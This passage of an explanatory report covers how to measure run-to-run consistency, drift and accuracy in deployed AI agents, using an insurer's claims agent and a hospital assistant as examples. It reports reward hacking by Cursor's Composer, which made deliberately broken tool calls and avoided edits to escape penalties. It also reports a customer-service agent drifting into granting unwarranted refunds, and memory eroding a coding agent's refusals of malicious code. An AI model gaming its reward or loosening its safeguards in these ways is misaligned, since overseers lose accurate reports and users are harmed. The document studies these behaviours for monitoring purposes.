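Yagubyan's tools never failed, slowed down or returned new data. This is the right design for isolating the model's own variation, but Yagubyan notes that it may overstate consistency in real use. In the insurer's system, two runs an hour apart could get different repair prices, and a time-out in one could lead the agent to estimate the cost itself. The runs would not be strict repeats, but the customer would still get a different payment.

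Rabanser and colleagues simulated some of this by making tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. Most models recovered, and their success rates on τ-bench hardly changed. The simulated faults didn't include plausible but outdated prices, which, unlike error messages, give the agent no sign that something went wrong.

An auditor who wants to rerun a disputed claim needs a record of the agent's actions and every tool's reply. Replaying the saved replies shows whether the model would decide the same way on the same information. Running the agent again with live tools shows instead what it would do today.

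### Accuracy has improved more than consistency

All six of Yagubyan's models date from 2024 and 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They also found that agents were more consistent across runs in which tools they chose than in the order they used them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when".

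Two of the group's results pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, illustrate the trend.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Mix of tools | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Order of tools | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Use of resources | 0.811 | 0.840 |

Outcome consistency barely rose, but a model also gets full marks on this measure for a task it fails in every run. The paper describes five runs per task, yet these accuracy and outcome consistency scores exactly fit three runs on each of the 26 tasks. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, and the number of tasks solved in every run must have risen from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. That is a large improvement for an insurer, and pass^k would show it, while outcome consistency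 does not.

A less accurate agent can score higher on outcome consistency. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.72, while one with 74.7% accuracy has 0.64. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes smaller models' high consistency to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Some of it is probably because failing the same task every time also counts as consistent.

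### How far benchmark scores move between identical runs

Most published agent scores come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on every bug, for a total of 60,000 runs.

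Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's scores in the simpler harness still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and its average success rate was 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.0. The insurer could lose a good deal of accuracy by lowering the temperature and still not get repeatable decisions.

The number of full runs that each of two agents needs before a tester can tell them apart follows from a standard formula:

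$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

*σ* is the standard deviation of the total score across identical runs, and *δ* is the improvement to detect. The two constants set a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. At the study's median *σ* of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Work on newer models finds similar noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, total scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three runs, though the top two agents and the last one ranked the same in every run. Scores are noisier on small benchmarks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs of a small model had scores that varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks.

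As with the maths problems at different server loads, a steady total can hide changes in individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the GLM-5.1 model, which averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. If switches are equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points.

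*SaaS-Bench* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the claims agent. It tests agents on ordinary business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Looking only at each model's best run would make both seem fairly competent.

Some benchmark operators now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of command-line tasks for agents, and its leaderboard accepts only entries with at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

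### Memory and time limits

When an agent installs software and runs programs, its results also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same harness and tasks but six different limits on memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

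The gain came from fewer crashes and from methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, crashes caused by the computing environment fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. Scores did not rise significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use those methods. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline resources added only 1.54 points.

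Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model replied more slowly in busy periods, but they did not measure this.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for its version 4.0, with a limit of eight hours for every task. Its maintainers now treat any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun all the trials. The insurer would benefit from the same rule, because if its IT department halved the memory available to the claims agent, the agent might fail to open a large batch of photographs and decide from the customer's description alone.

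### Which differences matter

An agent can reach the same decision whether it views the photographs before or after looking up prices, and either order is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this variety can even help, because an agent with several ways of doing a task may cope better when one is blocked. They suggest leaving the path out of the overall score where flexibility is valuable. An insurer could allow any order for most actions and still require the agent to check earlier claims before paying.

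Rabanser and colleagues warn that a company risks reputational damage and possibly legal liability if it refunds one customer but not another in the same circumstances. They also note that an agent that is right 60% of the time is much easier to manage if it always fails on the same tasks, because staff can learn which claims to handle themselves. But if nobody checked the agent's refusals, customers with those claims would gain nothing from its consistency.

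Repeated runs of one claim do not cover this risk, because customers describe a burst pipe in different words and attach different photographs. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, and on the airline tasks GPT-5.2 kept only 87% of its original success rate. GPT-5.5's success rate did not drop, though 26 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

The insurer could write pairs of claims that differ only in details its policy treats as irrelevant, such as the customer's name or the order of the documents, and run each claim several times. If two runs of the same claim get different decisions 6% of the time, and runs of the two claims in a pair get different decisions 15% of the time, the irrelevant details account for about 9 points of the disagreement. Staff can then read the pairs that got different decisions and look for the detail responsible.

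## How is drift measured in an agent that is meant to change?

If the hospital's assistant starts to answer differently, either something changed that shouldn't have, or ordinary variation is larger than staff thought. The insurer updates its claims agent to change its behavior, so when the agent's weekly score moves, staff need to know which part changed, whether they wanted the result, and which earlier version makes a fair comparison.

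### New models, instructions and tools

Staff choose some of the changes and know their dates, so they can test the agent before and after each one.

Replacing an agent's model can do lasting damage if the model also writes the agent's notes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions. At session 30 they replaced the model that maintains the memory, then compared the result with a matching run that kept the old model. Systems that store each entry separately kept almost the same facts either way. Systems in which the model keeps rewriting its own notes ranged from losing 64 percentage points more of the stored facts after the replacement to keeping 21 points more. A stronger model sometimes lost more than the weaker one it replaced.

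Instructions can largely determine how a model behaves. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, asked models whether and how they would answer someone who had challenged a forum post. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to reply 51.5% of the time when the prompt contained no policy. A one-sentence policy of declining raised this to 93.5%, and a policy of always engaging lowered it to zero.

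New tools introduce their own faults, especially if the agent writes them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents a harmless task that led them to build a tool, then a similar task in which the tool could cause harm. On average, 65.5% of these trials ended unsafely. In one example, an agent built a tool for removing personal details from customer records and reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The insurer would face the same risk if its agent built a tool for household claims and reused it on injury claims.

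### Memory that grows with use

Other changes happen while the agent works, without anyone deciding on each one. Zhu and colleagues describe several ways a growing memory can make an agent less accurate while its weights stay frozen. When the claims agent shortens its notes, it may leave out a customer's excess. If it keeps all its notes, its search may return another customer's excess. It may also find the right customer but use a figure from before the policy changed.

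A system that kept rewriting one summary had lost 88% of its facts by session 50 with GPT-4o mini, and 56% with the newer GPT-6 Luna. A system that searched the full history lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts still in storage fell by 37 points with either model. It rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The test prompt discouraged "I don't know" answers, so a deployed agent might give them a little more often.

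*Hippo* (2026) reports that two existing memory methods at first helped an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, but later lowered its score below that of the same agent without memory, while the number of stored entries kept growing. The paper proposes a rival method, which did better, so its choice of comparisons deserves some caution. But *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) also found that agents with a fixed model got worse at earlier tasks as they added strategies from new ones.

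Memory can alter what an agent is willing to do as well as what it knows. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary programming tasks for three rounds. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding a note that the memories were only for reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

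In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds too freely. Its safety score collapsed at round 60. The score came from only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs support the explanation that the high rating encouraged the refunds. An insurer whose agent keeps notes on customer ratings can expect the same pressure.

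### Skills that the agent writes for itself

A skill is a short document of instructions that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. Experts usually write skills, but agents increasingly write or revise their own. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills. In the three set-ups that also included self-written skills, expert skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points compared with no skills, while skills the agents wrote lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

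In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in the expert skills and improve the skills, 30 times in a row, with no test results to guide them. The average pass rate on the SkillsBench tasks was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30.

The rewrites mainly removed what the models would not have written themselves. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone, then checked which points in the expert's document appeared in them. After 30 rounds, 84.2% of the points found in all ten skills survived, compared with 23.1% of the points found in none. Restoring the lost points recovered much of the lost performance. In the insurer's case, the general advice to read the policy carefully would probably survive, while a fraud specialist's tip about one plumber's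 forged invoices would disappear.

One safeguard is to accept a rewritten skill only if it passes a test. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that self-written skills are useful in large part because of such checks. But the checks are far from reliable. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated trading and compared a permissive acceptance rule with a strict one. The strict rule halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but it also rejected good ones, raising missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. Under either rule, the check before acceptance agreed with performance on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, so the strict rule was safer mainly because it accepted fewer updates.

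### Training on live use

An agent's weights can also change during use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published two accounts of how it updates them.

The first concerns Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the company trains it on which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is

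$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new set of weights (a checkpoint) and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new checkpoint every five hours. Before each release, Cursor checks for significant regressions on tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. It also compared versions on live users and found that the newly trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

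Training on live use also taught Composer to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't credit the pre-release tests with catching it.

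At one checkpoint every five hours, a user who repeats yesterday's request may reach a model four or five versions newer.

### Comparing with last week or with week 0

All these changes can be small at each step. Suppose the insurer scores its agent on the same 400 old claims every week. Its true accuracy falls by half a point a week, and weekly scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run-to-run variation. The difference between two weekly scores then has a standard deviation of

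$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm only if two scores differed by more than 1.96 × 2.8, or about 5.5 points.

| Week | True fall since week 0 | Chance of an alarm against the previous week | Chance of an alarm against week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 5% | 76% |
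| 20 | 10 | 5% | 94% |

Comparing each week with the previous one does not reliably detect the decline, however long it lasts. It raises an alarm in 5.4% of weeks, compared with 5% for an unchanging agent, and about three in ten of those alarms would indicate an improvement. Comparing with week 0 will very probably detect the 10-point fall by week 20.

Noise in the week 0 score carries over into every later comparison. If the agent scored 3 points too high that week by chance, it will look 3 points worse in every later week. Running the week 0 version ten times and averaging the scores largely removes this problem, and the insurer then reaches an 80% chance of noticing the decline in week 12 instead of week 16. Fitting a straight line through all the weekly scores does about as well, reaching 80% in week 11, but only because this decline is steady.

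The skills studied by Guo and colleagues lost value in much this way. Between the fifth rewrite and the thirtieth, the pass rate fell by 3.7 points, or about 0.15 points per rewrite. Comparing each version only with the one before would have missed the decline. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an even slower change. As an agent collected experience from over 800 steps of harmless web tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The paper presents this persistence as proof that the rise was not random, but an early accident would also persist, because each check used the memory built up before it. Repeating the whole run from the start would settle whether the rise was random.

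Comparing the agent with its previous version is still useful for detecting sudden changes, such as the one in Shao and colleagues' refund agent, and for identifying the update responsible, so the insurer needs both comparisons.

### When the right answer has changed

A fixed baseline fails once the task changes. Suppose that in week 10 the insurer stops covering burst pipes in homes left unheated for more than 30 days. This reverses the correct decision on 40 of the 400 test claims. One agent learns the new rule and another does not, and both are otherwise right 90% of the time.

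| | Score with week 0 labels | Score with updated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that follows the new rule | 82% | 90% |
| Agent that ignores it | 90% | 82% |

Measured against the old labels, the agent that followed its instructions appears to have lost 8 points, and the other appears perfectly stable.

Resetting the baseline for all 400 claims would fix the labels but hide any real decline since week 0. As with the hospital's reference questions after a new guideline edition, staff should relabel the 40 claims, record who approved the new labels, and score those claims separately. They should keep comparing the other 360 with week 0.

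The same goes for behaviour that staff meant to change. If they edit the instructions to make the agent refer more claims to human adjusters, they can first write down the result they expect, such as a rise in referrals from 5% to between 10% and 14%, with no other rate moving by more than 2 points. A rise to 25% would then be drift in behaviour, even though staff wanted an increase.

Researchers need a separate test to see whether agents pick up a changed rule. Lin and colleagues gave their trading agents three episodes under one rule, then two after it changed. None of the nine methods they tested for learning from experience or carrying it forward helped agents adapt significantly better than an agent that learned nothing.

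That non-learning agent is also useful as a control. Live claims vary in difficulty with the seasons, so accuracy can fall even if the agent has not become worse. Suppose accuracy on new claims drops from 90% to 84% during a stormy winter. If a copy of the week 0 agent, with its old memory and instructions, scores 82% on the same claims, the claims have become harder and the updates have raised accuracy by 2 points. The insurer can run this control only until the provider retires the old model.

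### Testing that a new version is not much worse

The insurer wants evidence that an update does no harm before releasing it. A common rule is to block the release if the new version does significantly worse in a test. A harmful update can pass this check more easily when the test is small, because a test with few claims rarely finds a significant difference.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The insurer first sets a margin *m*, the largest loss it would accept, and releases the update only if the data rule out a bigger one:

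$$\hat{d} - 1.645 \times SE > -m$$

Here *d̂* is the new version's accuracy minus the old version's on the same claims, *SE* is the standard error of that difference, and 1.645 gives a 5% chance of approving a version that is worse by exactly the margin.

In the example that introduced the statistic *D*, an update changed the outcome of 36 of 400 claims. Suppose 20 of them went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 1 point, with a standard error of about √36/400, or 1.5 points. The fall is smaller than its standard error, so it is not significant by the usual test. But the lower limit is −1 − 1.645 × 1.5, or about −3.5 points, so the update fails if the margin is 2 points.

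The insurer may have tested too few claims. If the two versions were equally accurate and disagreed on 9% of claims, it would need to test about 1,400 claims for a four-in-five chance of passing. The margin should depend on the consequences of lower accuracy. For an insurer that decides 2,000 claims a week, a 2-point drop means 40 more wrong decisions every week.

Losses within the margin also add up. Ten updates that each lose just under 2 points against their predecessor could together lose almost 20. Frequent releases make this worse. At Composer's fastest pace of about 33 checkpoints a week, losing 0.1 points in each would total more than 3 points a week, though hardly any test could detect a single loss that small. Jackson and colleagues mention checking for regressions but give no margin and don't say whether Cursor also compares each checkpoint with a much older one. The insurer should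 test every update against both its predecessor and a fixed older version.

### Shadow runs and gradual release

Old claims can't represent everything that customers will send in the future. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live claims while the old version still makes the decisions. Staff compare the two sets of decisions before the new version affects any customer. The new version has to use a dummy payment tool, or the insurer would pay twice. Shadow runs don't work fully when the versions need different information. If the new version asks the customer for another photograph and the old one doesn't, nobody replies to the request, so the new version's final decision remains unknown.

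In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of real claims, then a larger one. The insurer should assign claims to versions at random and compare the same days, so that a storm affects both groups equally. Each version also needs its own copy of the memory. Otherwise, a recurring error in the new version could spread to the old one through the shared notes and make the two look alike.

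Giving the new version a small share of claims reveals only gross faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in upheld complaints from 2% of claims to 3%, the insurer needs about 3,800 claims in each group. If the new version handles 5% of 2,000 weekly claims, reaching that number would take 38 weeks. If it handles half, it would take about four weeks, but far more customers would be exposed to a possible fault in that time. An early stage at 5% is sensible for catching an agent that crashes or refuses everything, but staff shouldn't take a quiet week at that stage as evidence about complaints.

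### Changing one part at a time

If the insurer changes the model, the instructions and the memory in the same week and accuracy falls by 6 points, nobody can tell which change to undo. Li and colleagues avoid this by running each task with and without skills under otherwise identical conditions. Lin and colleagues switch off an agent's stored memories or skills at test time, which shows whether a gain depends on them.

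Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to the stages of a memory system. Suppose the claims agent answers 60% of questions about past claims correctly. When testers give it the right entries from its own notes, it gets 70%, and when they give it the original records, it gets 95%. Search accounts for 10 points of error, note-writing for 25, and the model's use of the information for the remaining 5, so a better search tool could remove at most a quarter of the errors.

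Testing parts separately can miss how they interact. In Li and colleagues' results, expert skills raised Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code but by 11.1 in OpenHands, another harness. An insurer that measured the benefit in Claude Code and then switched to OpenHands would get less than it expected. Three parts, each with an old and a new version, make eight combinations, and the insurer should test at least the one it plans to release.

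### The forum study

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects for agents that respond to public arguments. They used about 71,000 pairs of a post and a comment challenging it, from Reddit and a discussion site called Moltbook. They mainly measured how often the agent declined to reply.

On a Reddit forum about building computers, Claude Code declined 32% of the time when the researchers requested the model by its alias, "opus", which then pointed to Opus 4.6. It declined 7% of the time when they requested Opus 4.7 by name. The researchers' breakdown assigns only about 2.5 points of this 25-point gap to the model snapshot, 12.5 to the harness (which they call scaffolding) and 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt, although the paper's introduction presents the gap as the effect of a silent change of version.

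The breakdown is uncertain. It rests on 40 posts per condition, so the three shares correspond to one, five and four posts. The margins of error are about 15 points either way, though the three effects came out in the same order in two reruns. The gap also disappeared on the Moltbook forums. Opus 4.7 declined 7% of the time inside Claude Code and 8% outside it, so the harness can explain the gap only if it affected Opus 4.6 very differently.

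Other results in the paper are much firmer. The rate at which Opus 4.7 declined when it could read the challenge differed from the rate when it knew only that someone had replied by 5 points without a harness and by 31 points inside Claude Code, with at least 300 posts in every condition. Without a harness, the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 points across nine forums, but by only 3.3 points on the computer-building forum. An insurer that tested a new model only on burst-pipe claims could similarly miss a large change in how it handles theft claims.

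Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reproducible measurement requires pinning the snapshot, the alias, the harness and the system prompt. Their evidence supports this advice better than it supports the exact split among the four elements. The claims agent needs a longer list because it has a growing memory and a changing price database, which the forum agents lacked.

Their notes also show how a measurement fault can look like drift. When they ran more than four Claude Code sessions at once, the service began rejecting requests, and their software recorded the errors as decisions not to reply. On two forums the error rate reached 82%. Running one or two sessions at a time brought it below 2%.

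### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into a single number for systems in which several agents work together.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity in meaning of outputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tools; arguments |
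| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handover; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group and adds up the weighted averages:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

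The baseline is the first 20 interactions. The software recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, drift typically became detectable after 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. None of the data comes from deployed agents, though the paper sometimes obscures this, for instance when it describes its data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services". The simulation's assumptions determine how fast its agents decline, so the figures don't show how often real agents do. The comparison between stable and drifting systems is also partly circular. Drifting systems needed three times as much human intervention, but the rate of human intervention is one of the measures that define drift.

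The weights can also hide serious drift. Rath calls human intervention the "ultimate drift indicator" but gives it a weight of only 0.067, a third of the smallest group weight. If the claims agent suddenly needed a human to correct every decision while the other 11 measures stayed perfect, the index would fall to 0.93 and no alarm would sound. Even a total collapse in tool use would lower it only to 0.75, and the alarm sounds only below that value. Because the baseline is fixed to the first 20 interactions, every deliberate improvement that changes the agent's choice of tools or the length of its replies permanently lowers the index.

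## Can a loss of accuracy be detected without knowing the right answers?

Most of the measures in the Agent Stability Index do not need labels, which are known right answers or outcomes used to score a system's output. Software can compute these measures cheaply every night from the agent's records, whereas labels cost money or arrive late. At the hospital, a pharmacist has to look up each dose. At the insurer, a wrong refusal may come to light only when the customer wins a complaint months later. Many monitoring systems therefore track inputs and outputs and treat a change in either as a warning that accuracy may have fallen.

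### Measuring a change in questions or answers

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a scoring model. It needs only the share of cases in each category:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here *q* is a category's share in the earlier period and *p* its share now. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward.

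| Type of question | Before | After | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Drug interactions | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Children's doses | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.125 |

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Under both thresholds, a tripling of questions about children counts as a small change, though the hospital would want to know about it.

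The bands also don't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of categories and *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With 20 categories and 200 questions in each period, that is 0.19, so a typical week would count as a small change under the rule of thumb. With 20,000 questions in each period, it is 0.002. The index is also infinite if a category appears in only one of the periods, as when nurses first ask about a newly licensed drug.

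The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on the direction of the comparison. PSI is the sum of the values in both directions (0.072 and 0.053 in the example). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rabanser and colleagues used to compare agents' tools, measures each distribution against the average of the two and is always finite.

Free text doesn't come in categories, so one option is to turn every question into an embedding and test whether this month's embeddings come from the same distribution as last month's. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used to compare sampled replies, also works for this test. Staff can apply the same statistics to the assistant's answers.

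### A guideline changes and the statistics stay the same

Suppose an assistant answers nurses' questions using a pinned version of the guidelines, and a regulator lowers a maximum dose in June. The assistant keeps giving the old figure. Assume that 5% of the questions concern that dose and that nothing else has changed since May.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of questions, against May | 0 | 0 |
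| PSI of answers, against May | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding distance, against May | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 92% |

In practice the first three rows would show a little random variation, but no more in June than in any other month.

A better statistic wouldn't help. If *f*(*x*) is the assistant's answer to question *x*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x p(x)\,\Pr\left[f(x) \text{ is right} \mid x\right]$$

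A monitor without labels can observe how often each question comes up, *p*(*x*), and what the assistant replies, *f*(*x*). The regulator's new dose limit changed whether the reply is right, but it changed neither *p*(*x*) nor *f*(*x*). The hospital's records therefore have the same distribution in June as in May, and any alarm computed from them is equally likely to sound in either month. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm in June.

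Sepsis prediction is a well-known example. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis, replacing criteria based on general signs of inflammation with ones based on organ dysfunction. The patients arriving at hospitals had not changed, but models trained on the old definition were now predicting a condition that doctors no longer diagnosed that way. Validation studies found that such models performed erratically against the new definition, according to Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

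### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if they also determine how right answers depend on inputs in the new period. The data don't determine this without some assumption about what has changed, and researchers commonly make one of two assumptions.

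Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to each input stays the same and the old data includes every kind of new input. The owner can then estimate the new accuracy by reweighting old test results to match the new mix. Suppose the assistant's tests showed 98% accuracy on adult doses, 96% on interactions and 88% on children's doses. Accuracy averages 97.0% with the old mix of questions and 96.0% with the new one, so the hospital can estimate the effect of the children's ward without labelling any new answers. The estimate fails if the tests covered teenagers and the ward asks about newborns, or if a guideline change alters the right answers.

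Label shift is the reverse, in which some right answers become more or less common but the cases with a given right answer look the same as before. Suppose 5% of the insurer's claims are fraudulent, and the agent flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 8.75% of all claims. If it flags 12.5% one month, and fraudulent and honest claims each look as they always did, fraud must have risen to 10%, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%. The agent's accuracy across all claims has then fallen from 94.3% to 93.5%.

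Under covariate shift, the insurer instead assumes that a flagged claim is still 46% likely to be fraudulent and that more suspicious claims are coming in. Its accuracy estimate for the same month is then 92.3%. The insurer cannot tell from the unlabelled data which estimate to believe, and Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method works for both kinds of shift. Both estimates are wrong if fraudsters have learned to forge better invoices.

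Garg and colleagues' own method uses the model's confidence. If 8% of answers were wrong in testing, the owner finds the confidence level that 8% of the test answers fell below. If 11% of new answers fall below that level, the estimated accuracy is 89%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, and they seem sensible to track when a provider returns token probabilities. The method does not detect the June problem, because the assistant is as confident of the old dose as it was in May.

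### Drift and accuracy in hospital data

Inputs can also drift without affecting accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system near Toronto. They used a model that checked each image for 14 conditions. They combined the model's 14 outputs with 512 numbers describing the image, then used the maximum mean discrepancy to test whether X-rays from different months differed.

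When the first wave of COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the drift test detected the change in the data, though with a delay. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients with a condition from those without it, hardly changed, so the detection was a false alarm for anyone using drift as a stand-in for accuracy. But Kore and colleagues used labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and they acknowledge that drift can distort such labels too. They also averaged the AUC over 14 conditions, which hid larger changes in the scores for single conditions.

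The test was more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. With 500 X-rays in each group, it never came close to detecting a rise in the share of men, even at the largest increase they tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

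A second Toronto study found a closer link between detected shifts and lost accuracy. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, replayed the records of 143,049 inpatients at seven hospitals from 2010 to 2020 through a model that predicted death within two weeks. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the detector flagged a shift and the model got worse for several groups of patients. After one of these changes, the AUC for people with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26. When two other hospitals upgraded a third test, for heart damage, the detector found no shift. The researchers picked changes they thought might do harm, so the study provides little evidence of how often an ordinary drift alarm would be worth acting on.

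The paper reports that during the pandemic, a model retrained after each drift alarm had an AUC 0.44 higher than a locked one. That figure is hard to accept. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the locked model must have scored 0.56 or less, little better than guessing. Yet on test data from 2019 and 2020, the original model scored 0.75 to 0.87 across the main disease groups. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers.

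Kore and colleagues reasonably suggest using a drift alarm as a prompt to collect labels. The hospital would have noticed its new children's ward this way, but it would still need some other means of noticing the new dose limit.

### Checking a random sample

The other means is to check some answers. If a pharmacist reviews 400 answers drawn at random from June and finds 368 correct, the estimate is 92%, with a 95% margin of error of

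$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points either way. The range of 89.3% to 94.7% rules out May's 97%. The margin is practically the same whether the nurses asked 10,000 questions that month or a million, and halving it takes four times as many checks. At five minutes an answer, 400 checks take 33 hours.
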